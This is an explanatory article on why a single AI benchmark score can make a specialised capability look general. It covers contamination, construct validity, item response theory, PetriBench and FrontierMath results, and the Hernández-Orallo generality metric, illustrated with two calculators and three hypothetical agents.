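# Why a single benchmark can make a specialised AI capability look general

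## What makes a model's capability general rather than specialised?

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, called items, with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) writes a short answer to each item, and a program checks whether it exactly matches the correct one. The model's score is the share of items it gets right. Other benchmarks cover programming, science questions or common sense. Most are public, anyone can rerun them, and every system gets the same items, which is much of the reason researchers rely on them.

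A benchmark score measures how well a model did on a particular set of items, but people usually want to know whether it has a more general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that when a model does well on a mathematics benchmark, researchers usually credit it with a general ability to reason mathematically. Whether solving the items shows that ability is disputed. Kearns points out that users and policymakers care whether the system can do mathematics, much more than how it does on any particular benchmark, because that ability decides whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children.

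The definition of a capability is itself debatable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses one from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". Because the definition requires reliable success, no finite list of successes proves that a system has a capability. A failure doesn't prove that the system lacks it either, because a model may solve a problem and then lose the mark by writing the answer in the wrong format. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) concludes that evaluators cannot observe a capability directly and have to infer it from performance on varied tasks.

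A system's capability is how difficult the problems it can solve are, and its generality is how evenly it solves the problems in a domain up to that level of difficulty.

### Two calculators

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) explains the difference with two calculators. One can multiply only even numbers, so it returns 168 for 12 × 14 but fails on 13 × 15. Nobody would call it a general multiplying machine. The other, an ordinary pocket calculator, also fails on most multiplications, because most whole numbers are too long for its display, yet people call it general for multiplication.

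The two calculators differ in which problems they fail on. The pocket calculator fails when the numbers get longer and the problems therefore get harder, so its capability is limited but not specialised. The even-number calculator is specialised because it fails on some kinds of problem that are no harder than those it solves. For example, it can solve 12 × 14 but not 13 × 15.

An overall score can fail to show which kinds of problem a machine can solve. Suppose a test has 100 multiplications. One machine is reliable only when both factors are even, which is true of 25 of the problems, spread evenly over short and long numbers. A pocket calculator can handle only short numbers, and 25 of the problems, with both odd and even factors, are short enough for it. Both machines score 25%, but someone who needs to multiply two short numbers can always rely on the pocket calculator, and can rely on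 the other machine only if both numbers are even.

Making a model more capable does not by itself make it more general. A calculator with a twelve-digit display is more capable than one with an eight-digit display, but equally general. A calculator that worked only on even numbers could multiply enormous ones if its display were endless, but it still couldn't calculate 3 × 5.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo argue that a system can fail at hard problems and still count as general, because the stricter standard is unusable. They studied video games, a class of problems so open that a system that excels at all of them looks infeasible. The no-free-lunch theorems might seem to rule out general systems altogether, since they prove that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo reply that this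 obstacle disappears if very difficult problems are treated as less likely than easy ones. A system can then be good at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty.

Calling a capability general requires specifying a domain and ranking difficulty independently of the tested system's failures. A pocket calculator, for example, is general for multiplication but useless for writing proofs. If odd factors counted as "hard", a calculator that worked only on even numbers would qualify as a general machine of limited capability. This is a real risk because Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo estimate difficulty from the results of a set of AI systems, and they note that the estimates change when the set changes. If most systems in the set failed on the same kind of problem, those problems would be rated difficult. Researchers can also rank problems by their structure or by how well people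 do on them.

### Two ways to misread a score

One error is to treat success on one kind of problem as success on all kinds. The GSM8K paper describes its word problems as a probe of "informal reasoning ability". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K a generally valid benchmark for grade-school mathematics questions, but ask for more clarity where the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". A model with a perfect GSM8K score might still fail a simple puzzle about who sits next to whom, and the benchmark provides too little evidence to tell whether it would.

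The other error is to take success at one level of difficulty for success at higher levels. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school competition in mathematics that contestants sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. If a benchmark reuses those questions, the score will not predict how a model copes with the same mathematics on larger numbers, where, they write, language models struggle. (A model that can run a calculator program may have no such trouble, but the AIME score would not reveal that either.)

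Each error needs its own test. To look for specialisation, a tester keeps the difficulty steady and changes the kind of problem, for example by replacing even factors with odd ones of the same length. To find the limit of a capability, the tester keeps the kind of problem fixed and raises the difficulty. Testing the even-number calculator on longer and longer even numbers would show how long a number it can handle, but would never reveal that it fails on odd ones. If the tester changes both things at once and the calculator fails on two long odd numbers, the cause could be the length, the oddness, or both.

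Knowing whether a capability is general or specialised also helps users predict where a system will fail. If a general system can handle tasks up to a known difficulty, users can trust it on easier ones. A specialised system may fail even on easy tasks of some kinds, so users can't rely on it for easy tasks until they know which kinds those are.

### Contamination

A model can be specialised in the published items of a benchmark, which is even narrower than being specialised in one kind of problem. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorised answer but fail on a new problem that is no harder. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways contamination happens. Developers collect training text from the web and pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts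 and teaching materials that work through its problems. Benchmark-like questions and answers also appear in the example sets that developers use for later training. Some developers deliberately include benchmark items to rank higher on a leaderboard.

Researchers still disagree about how common this is. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Base models have been through only the first and largest stage of training. When leaked items earned no credit, some scores fell substantially and the ranking of the models changed.

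*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source language models, reports a less worrying result for its own data. The developers searched the data for overlaps with 208 benchmarks and found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of it, then removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. That is good practice, but the percentage counts documents, not benchmark items, and a tiny share of the documents in a very large collection could hold an entire test. The search also looked for matching runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words), so it could miss a paraphrase or a translation. The two findings are compatible, because one developer may have clean data while others do not.

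*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable method for detecting contamination. It concludes that not every high score is contaminated, but that evaluators can rarely rule contamination out. The most direct check is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty. Bean and colleagues note that researchers did this for GSM8K and saw performance drop significantly, which they read as a likely sign of contamination.

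### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the general form of this problem long before computer scientists did. They cannot measure reasoning ability or anxiety directly, so they write a test and then have to show that the answers reflect the quality they want to measure. That quality is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

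*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes two ways a test can fall short. It may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as when a benchmark for "reasoning" contains only arithmetic. Irrelevant factors, such as a strict answer format or a memorised answer key, may also affect the scores.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, criticises many benchmark makers for testing reasoning directly instead of first breaking it down into narrow tasks, as psychologists would. One such task is continuing a sequence such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Success on this task supports a claim about continuing sequences, but a claim about reasoning also needs results from other tasks, such as logical syllogisms and planning problems. The combined score should then relate to scores for neighbouring abilities, such as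 working memory, in the way theory predicts. Freiesleben takes these expected relations from research on people and concedes that language models may be organised differently.

Bean and colleagues checked how much of this work benchmark makers do. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening for eligibility with a language model, GPT-4o mini, left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, all of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, the reviewers recorded what its authors wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed based on the results.

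Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined the ability they set out to measure. But the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, because the term has many possible meanings or no clear one ("harmlessness" is their example), so only about 41% of the benchmarks rested on a widely agreed definition. In 61.2% of cases the ability was a composite of several smaller ones, and a single score for a composite can hide specialisation by averaging a strong part with a weak one. Items were often chosen for convenience, with 12.3% of the benchmarks using only readily available data and another 27.0% relying on it in part. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid for its purpose.

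These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each read a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was a middling 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, though public claims about AI rely heavily on some of them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the general shortage of validity evidence and calls many benchmarks "largely useless", but the review does not support such a harsh conclusion. A benchmark may measure what its creators intended even if they never gave others a reason to believe it does.

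### Intelligence, skill and generality

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill at a task is the wrong measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

Chollet's argument depends on how a system acquired its skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other tasks. Strong play is therefore decent evidence that a person has those abilities, but not that a machine does, because developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's word, by building in their own knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997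 and could do nothing beyond chess. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but in a version with 16 of the full game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the system being opened to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and he accepts that measuring skill is enough when one only wants the task done. His question, whether a system can learn new tasks, is also separate from whether it can handle a whole domain. A pocket calculator is general for multiplication, but it has learned nothing, and on Chollet's account all the intelligence came from its engineers. Even success across a whole domain is therefore weak evidence that a system could learn a task new to both it and its developers.

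In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluation should drop the concept of intelligence altogether, because it has no stable definition and tests of it predict practical usefulness poorly. They compare models' results on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They find that a model ahead on one is not necessarily ahead on the other. This mismatch is suggestive at most, since voters may also reward tone and layout, and it does not show which measure is at fault.

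One proposal is that evaluators pursue generality instead of intelligence. Its proponents think evaluators can do this without believing in a single hidden capacity or in a fixed list of tasks that matter. They give the example of engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who decides in advance to build only for handball and badminton gets a robot that fails at polo. Its proponents also respond to the objection that a narrow system is fine if it does its job, arguing that jobs change and narrow systems break when that happens.

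Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. By that measure, the two calculators are equally general, because each scores 25%. But a few pages later they acknowledge that two systems can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so an evaluation has to look at how success changes as difficulty rises. If success were plotted against the length of the numbers, the pocket calculator would stay at 100% until the numbers became too long for its display and then drop to zero, while the even-number calculator would score 25% at every length.

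## How can one score hide the effect of problem difficulty?

A benchmark score is an average over items, so it depends on how hard the items are as well as on how capable the model is. The same model can score 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one. Exam boards face this problem when one year's paper is harder than the last. Psychologists address it with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items from the same table of answers.

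### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version of the theory gives the probability P that a test taker solves an item:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of solving it.

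Discrimination, written a, is how sharply an item separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. If a is 1, someone one unit of ability above the item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and someone one unit below solves it 27% of the time. If a is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. A negative value means weaker test takers do better on the item than stronger ones. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo say a well-chosen set of problems should contain no such items.

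Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe Birnbaum's 1968 procedure for estimating both. It starts with a rough guess at each system's ability, such as its number of correct answers. A program treats those guesses as true and finds the item difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table of answers. Then it treats the item values as true, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats the two steps until the fit is good enough.

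The formula shows how changing the items changes a score. If every item has a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 solves 88% of the items with a difficulty of −1 and 12% of those with a difficulty of 3. It therefore scores about 73% on a test with 80 of the easier items and 20 of the harder ones, but about 27% on a test with 20 easier items and 80 harder ones.

A difficulty curve, which plots a system's success rate against item difficulty, is more informative than either average. (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo call it an agent characteristic curve.) Two real systems' curves can cross, but the formula rules this out because it gives the system with the higher θ a better chance on every item with positive discrimination. Under the formula, a different mix of items could widen or narrow the gap between the systems, but only luck could change which one came first.

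### Ceilings and floors

Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5, and every item has a discrimination of 1. They score 98% and 99% on items with a difficulty of 0, 38% and 62% on items with a difficulty of 4.5, and about 1% and 2% on items with a difficulty of 9. The difference in ability is the same each time, but only the items with a difficulty of 4.5 would detect it reliably.

A score gives less information about ability near the top of its range, which is called a ceiling effect, and near the bottom, which is called a floor effect. In the two-parameter formula, the information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. An item that a model solves half the time therefore gives about as much information as 25 equally discriminating items that it solves 99% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more near the ceiling, where two wrong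 keys in a hundred are enough to hide the whole difference between a model that deserves 98% and one that deserves 100%.

Benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes an early OpenAI test on grade-school word problems, in which children aged nine to twelve scored 60% and the model scored 55%. By 2023 the same exam was easy for the company's best model, and researchers needed harder ones.

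### PetriBench

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri nets to generate similar problems at three levels of difficulty. Engineers draw Petri nets to model systems where many things happen at once, such as communication protocols and manufacturing lines. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them.

Take a net with two places and one transition. The first place holds two tokens and the second holds none. Each time the transition fires, it removes one token from the first place and adds two to the second. After one firing the places hold one and two tokens, and after another they hold none and four. The first place is then empty, so the transition can't fire again. PetriBench has six tasks, all of which can be tried on this small net:

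| Task | Question | Answer for the small net |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Token Steps | What is the smallest number of firings that puts a given number of tokens in a given place? | Two, to get at least three tokens in the second place |
| Reachable Markings | How many arrangements of tokens can occur within a given number of firings, counting the first? | Three, within three firings |
| L0 liveness | Is a given transition permanently unable to fire? | No |
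| L4 liveness | Whatever has happened so far, can a given transition always fire again at some later point? | No |
| Deadlock | Can the net reach a state in which nothing can fire? | Yes |
| Boundedness | Is there a limit to the number of tokens in every place? | Yes, at most four |

The benchmark's own nets are far larger. An easy Deadlock question has about 26 transitions on average and a hard one about 116.

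A program generates the nets using two main controls. The first sets the amount of structure that determines the answer. In Minimum Token Steps, for example, the shortest solution takes 20 to 50 firings at the easy level, 80 to 110 at the medium level and 140 to 170 at the hard level. The second adds distractors, which are extra paths and cycles that don't change the answer. Deadlock nets have none at the easy level and many at the hard level. Reachable Markings has no distractor control because anything extra that can fire may change the count.

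Difficulty here is defined mainly by the structure of the problems, not by the tested systems' results. Results did have some influence, because Koussios and colleagues chose the generator's remaining settings by trial so that scores fell consistently as the nets grew. Hard questions are also longer, averaging about 8,100 tokens against 2,400 for easy ones, but length alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores. When Koussios and colleagues gave four models a quarter of the questions in a format almost four times as long, the models scored slightly higher at every difficulty level.

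Each level has 1,600 questions: 400 each for Minimum Token Steps and Reachable Markings, and 200 for each of the other four tasks. The models had no tools and one attempt per question. Half the questions at each level require a yes or no, with equal numbers of each, and a model that guesses gets half of those right. It has almost no chance of guessing the number that the other questions require. The floor is therefore about 25%, not zero, which matters for any comparison between levels. (A three-parameter version of item response theory has a term for guessing.)

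Koussios and colleagues tested 21 models in 36 configurations, counting each setting of reasoning effort separately. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Five of the configurations, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored as follows:

| Model and reasoning effort | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 96.8% | 74.5% | 41.3% |
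| Claude Opus 5, extra-high | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 92.9% | 81.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |

Gemini ranked first of all 36 configurations on the easy questions and thirteenth on the hard ones. Claude Opus 5 scored four points lower than Gemini on the easy questions but thirty points higher on the hard ones. With 1,600 questions at each level, these gaps are too large to be luck, so a single ability value for each model cannot describe the results.

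The ranking of the two models depends on the mix of questions. If a benchmark contains only easy and hard items, and e is the share of easy ones, Gemini's expected score is 96.8e + 41.3(1 − e) and Claude's is 92.7e + 71.7(1 − e). Gemini scores higher only when more than about 88% of the items are easy. At 90% easy, Gemini leads by 91.3% to 90.6%. At 50%, Claude leads by 82.2% to 69.1%. Two benchmarks with different mixes can therefore rank the models in opposite orders even if both sets of measurements are correct.

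The easy questions also show a ceiling effect. Gemini at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort and xAI's Grok 4.6 at extra-high effort all score between 95% and 97% on them, but between 41% and 78% on the hard questions. The hard questions are best for comparing the strongest models, but they are almost no help in comparing the weaker ones. Half of the 36 configurations score 28% or less on them, about what guessing would produce, while the same configurations range from 24% to 58% on the easy questions.

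### Reasoning effort

All three GPT-5.6 Sol rows show the same model, but its curve changes with the setting. Going from medium to extra-high effort adds 14 points on the easy questions and 47 on the hard ones. Someone who tested only easy questions would conclude that the extra effort made little difference. When Koussios and colleagues turned off the model's internal reasoning and tested it on a quarter of the questions, it scored 25.7%, no better than guessing, compared with 54.3% at medium effort.

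A difficulty curve therefore describes a model at a particular reasoning setting. Koussios and colleagues found that settings with similar names often produced very different amounts of reasoning in different companies' models, so the names are a poor guide for comparing them.

More effort doesn't always help, either. On hard Minimum Token Steps questions, Gemini scored 36.8% at medium effort but only 7.8% at high effort. Its output limit may explain the drop. Gemini could write at most 65,536 tokens per question, while the limit for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was 128,000, and a model that reasons for longer is more likely to run out of space before it answers. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. But if Gemini had matched its medium-effort score on that one task, its hard total would have been about 48.5%, and the curves would still have crossed, with Gemini leading Claude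 only when more than about 85% of the items were easy.

### Strengths on particular tasks

Koussios and colleagues used the first principal component to measure how similarly models rank across the six PetriBench tasks. This component is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between models.

With two tasks, the first principal component can be drawn as a line on a chart. Each model is a point, with its score on one task along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. If models that do well on one task also do well on the other, the points lie close to a sloping line. A model's position along that line is its score on the first principal component, and its distance from the line is the information that this combined score leaves out. With six tasks the chart has six axes, but the calculation works the same way.

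The first principal component accounts for 91.7% of the variation between models on the easy questions, 87.3% on the medium ones and 78.9% on the hard ones. Koussios and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling their data, and both drops were clearly larger than zero. Six standardised scores would give a share of about 92% if every pair correlated at 0.90, and about 79% if every pair correlated at 0.75.

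Model rankings differ more between the tasks when the questions are harder. For example, with both models at extra-high effort, Grok 4.6 leads Claude Opus 5 by 74.0% to 54.8% on hard Minimum Token Steps questions, which require a search for the shortest route to a target. But Claude leads by 72.2% to 27.0% on hard Reachable Markings questions, which require a complete count. If the two tasks differed only in difficulty, the more capable model would lead on both, so at least one of the models must have a strength or weakness specific to a task.

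These results don't establish which of the two is specialised. That would require questions of equal difficulty from both tasks, but Koussios and colleagues warn that the generator's settings are not comparable between tasks, so a "hard" question in one may not be as hard as a "hard" question in another. They also found that what makes a question hard differs between models. For example, adding distractors to Deadlock nets hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash far more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Item response theory, however, gives each item a single difficulty for all models.

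Part of the fall may also come from guessing. Only five of the 36 configurations scored above 55% on the hard Boundedness questions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort, scored 54% on the easy questions, 46% on the medium ones and 58% on the hard ones, which looks like guessing. Someone who guesses on 200 yes-or-no questions will typically score three or four points above or below 50%, and such random differences weaken the agreement between tasks even if no model has any special strength. Guessing can't explain the contrast between Grok and Claude, though, because both tasks in that comparison require a number.

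Even at the hard level, most of the variation is shared. The models' overall ranking on PetriBench is also close to their ranking on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a correlation of 0.94 across 28 configurations. People disagree about the separate question of whether a shared component this large makes one benchmark sufficient. Because all six tasks concern Petri nets, these results don't show how evenly the models perform across other subjects.

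### A ceiling in research mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, now has 43 problems.

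Not long ago, every model scored very low on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in the older version, or 13%. In a second run, it got the same score but solved a partly different set of problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the revised version.

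In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. According to systems-analysis.ru, two of the 43 problems are public and the main scores use only the private ones, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. Even a much more capable model could beat Astra by only one problem.

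OpenAI's access to some of the FrontierMath problems gave one of its earlier models, GPT-5.4 Pro, no visible advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 older Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

Epoch AI also published a much harder test that month, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). It contains 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 unsolved problems. To score, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so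 that a program can check every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved one about infinite graphs for $218 and proved another about prime factors for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were 13 points apart on Tier 4, but here both scored zero. A score of zero is also imprecise, because a model with a 3% chance of solving each conjecture would still fail on all 68 about one time in eight.

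Astra could repeat its two successes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved the first conjecture six times out of six and the second four times out of four. It also solved three others at least once, two of them in only one of three attempts. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The three extra solutions don't count towards Astra's score of 3%.

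The drop from 97.6% on Tier 4 to 3% on the Erdős conjectures can't be attributed to difficulty alone. The Tier 4 problems have known answers, whereas Bloom chose from conjectures that no one had managed to solve by August 2026, including the AI systems that had already solved some of the others. The subjects differ too, since FrontierMath covers most major branches of mathematics while the Erdős list leans heavily towards number theory and combinatorics.

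Formalising a proof takes work beyond finding it. When an OpenAI model resolved an earlier Erdős problem, the written argument took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the argument relied on. A model could find a correct proof and still spend its $300 budget before it finished translating the proof into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

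Astra's score also depends on the fixed budget. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost, so the 17 cannot be compared with Astra's two.

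## How can generality be measured separately from capability?

A difficulty curve shows how far a system gets before the problems become too hard, and how reliably it solves the easier ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) expresses each of these as a number. The calculation works for a single person, animal or AI system (an "agent") and needs only its success rate at each difficulty level.

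### From a curve to two numbers

Write ψ(h) for the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5. Unlike an average score, capability counts every level of difficulty equally, however many items the test has at that level. If 80% of a test's items are at difficulty 5 or below, this agent scores 80%, but its capability is still 5.

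The next quantity, called the first moment, counts each success in proportion to its difficulty:

M = ∫hψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the problems the agent solves. For the agent that solves everything up to 5, the average is 2.5, which is half its capability. No other curve with the same area has a lower average, because all of this agent's successes are already at the easy end. An agent that misses some easy problems and solves harder ones instead has a higher average. The spread measures how far the curve departs from that ideal:

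S = √(2M − Ψ²)

The expression under the root is zero when the average difficulty of the solved problems is half the capability. Taking the root puts the spread, S, in the same units as difficulty. Generality is 1/S, so it is infinite when the spread is zero.

In practice, success usually falls gradually as difficulty rises. In *I.G*, an earlier technical report on the measure, Hernández-Orallo (2018) proves that if this decline follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. An agent with a capability of 5 and a spread of 1 would solve about 84% of problems at difficulty 4, half at difficulty 5 and 16% at difficulty 6.

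If the whole curve moves two units to the right, and the agent solves all the tasks in the gap this leaves at the easy end, capability Ψ rises by 2 and spread S stays the same. This happens, for example, when a calculator gets a longer display. If two agents both have a spread of zero, the more capable one solves everything the other solves.

### Three agents with the same average

Suppose a test has the same number of problems at every difficulty level from 0 to 10, and half the problems at each level are algebra and half are geometry. Agent A solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond. Agent B solves all the algebra and none of the geometry. Agent C fails everything below 5 and solves everything above it, as it might if it had memorised the answers to the harder half.

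| Agent | Average score | Capability Ψ | First moment M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 50% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | 50% | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

B's success rate is 0.5 at every level, so its capability is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Its first moment is 0.5 × 50 = 25, and its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. All three agents have the same average score and capability, and only the spread distinguishes them.

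Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale the spread so that they can compare tests with different ranges of difficulty. If q is the highest difficulty on the test, the calculation starts from x = S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ)) − 1, which is −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Normalised generality is the square root of x's size, with the opposite sign to x. It is therefore +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. (The formula as printed takes the root of x itself, which doesn't work for A.)

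An agent that tosses a coin on every problem has the same flat curve as B, so a spread of 5 doesn't prove that an agent is specialised. Repeating each problem would distinguish the two agents, because B always solves the same ones. In the 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo counts a problem as solved only if the agent would succeed on it in at least a set share of attempts, such as 70%. By that rule the coin-tosser solves nothing, while B still solves half the problems.

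### Why one subject is not enough

If the tester uses only the algebra problems, A and C get the same results as before. B now scores 100% at every level, so its capability is 10 and its spread is √(100 − 100) = 0. B, the most specialised of the three by subject, therefore looks perfectly general and twice as capable as A.

Harder algebra problems would not correct this, just as testing with longer even numbers would never reveal that a calculator multiplies only even ones. Using only the geometry problems doesn't help either, because B solves none of them. Ψ, M and S are then all zero, and the formula gives infinite generality to an agent that solves nothing. A generality figure is therefore meaningless unless capability is reported with it.

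Testing both subjects at a single difficulty would show that B is specialised. At difficulty 3, A solves everything, B solves only the algebra and C solves nothing. But the tester would not learn where A's limit lies, and would take C for a very weak agent. To tell all three apart, the tester has to vary the difficulty within each subject.

The tester doesn't need to know the subjects in advance, though. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example with 24 items across four domains, in which one agent fails every item in one domain. Someone who grouped the items differently might miss the gap, but the agent's difficulty curve still shows failures at every level of difficulty. The spread reflects such a gap as long as the test includes problems from the neglected domain, although it doesn't identify the domain.

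### The earlier version and the video games

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo defined generality differently in 2018. They took the variance of an agent's scores at each level of difficulty, added the variances together and used the reciprocal:

generality = 1/Σσ²(h)

The variance σ²(h) is zero if the agent gets the same score on every problem of difficulty h, and grows as those scores diverge. Because scores are compared only within a difficulty level, an agent is not penalised for doing worse on harder problems.

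This version works poorly when an answer can only be right or wrong. The variance at each level is then p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it adds no information to the difficulty curve. If the levels run from 1 to 10, B's variance is 0.25 at each, which adds up to 2.5 and gives a generality of 0.4. A and C have zero variance at every level, so both are rated infinitely general, even though C fails every easy problem. The 2021 measure distinguishes A from C because it depends on the difficulty levels at which each succeeds.

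Variance is more informative when problems are graded with partial credit rather than pass/fail, because agents with the same average can then differ in how even their scores are. For example, an agent that earns half marks on every problem and one that earns full marks on half the problems and nothing on the rest both average 50%, but the first has a variance of zero and the second has a variance of 0.25.

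Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the 2018 measure to two sets of video games with graded scores. One was a collection of Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s, for which they gathered results for about 40 AI techniques from about a dozen papers. The other was the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, where 23 programs played 49 games that were new to them. Each program tried each game's five levels five times, for a total of 28,175 attempts. They estimated the difficulties using item response theory, so the difficulties depended on how these same systems performed.

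Overall variance, which ignores difficulty, made stronger players look more specialised. Ability correlated with the evenness of a system's scores at −0.68 on the Atari games and −0.84 in the competition. When the measure accounted for difficulty, the correlations between ability and generality were only −0.16 and −0.03. Most of the unevenness therefore came from strong players doing well on easier games and badly on harder ones, as A does.

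Individual programs could also be more even in one sense than in the other. AIJim, which used a search method that works well in several related domains, had uneven scores overall but high generality. NovTea, which was tuned more specifically, had even scores overall but medium to low generality.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo conclude that progress on these games did not come mainly from a loss of generality. Their conclusion is reasonable but tentative, because the correlations compare systems with one another rather than tracking the field over time. With only 23 programs in the competition, a moderate relationship in either direction could also go undetected.

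### People, other animals and AI systems

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the 2021 measure to results from very different tests. Some of them were:

| Test | Agents | Mean normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in a maze | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
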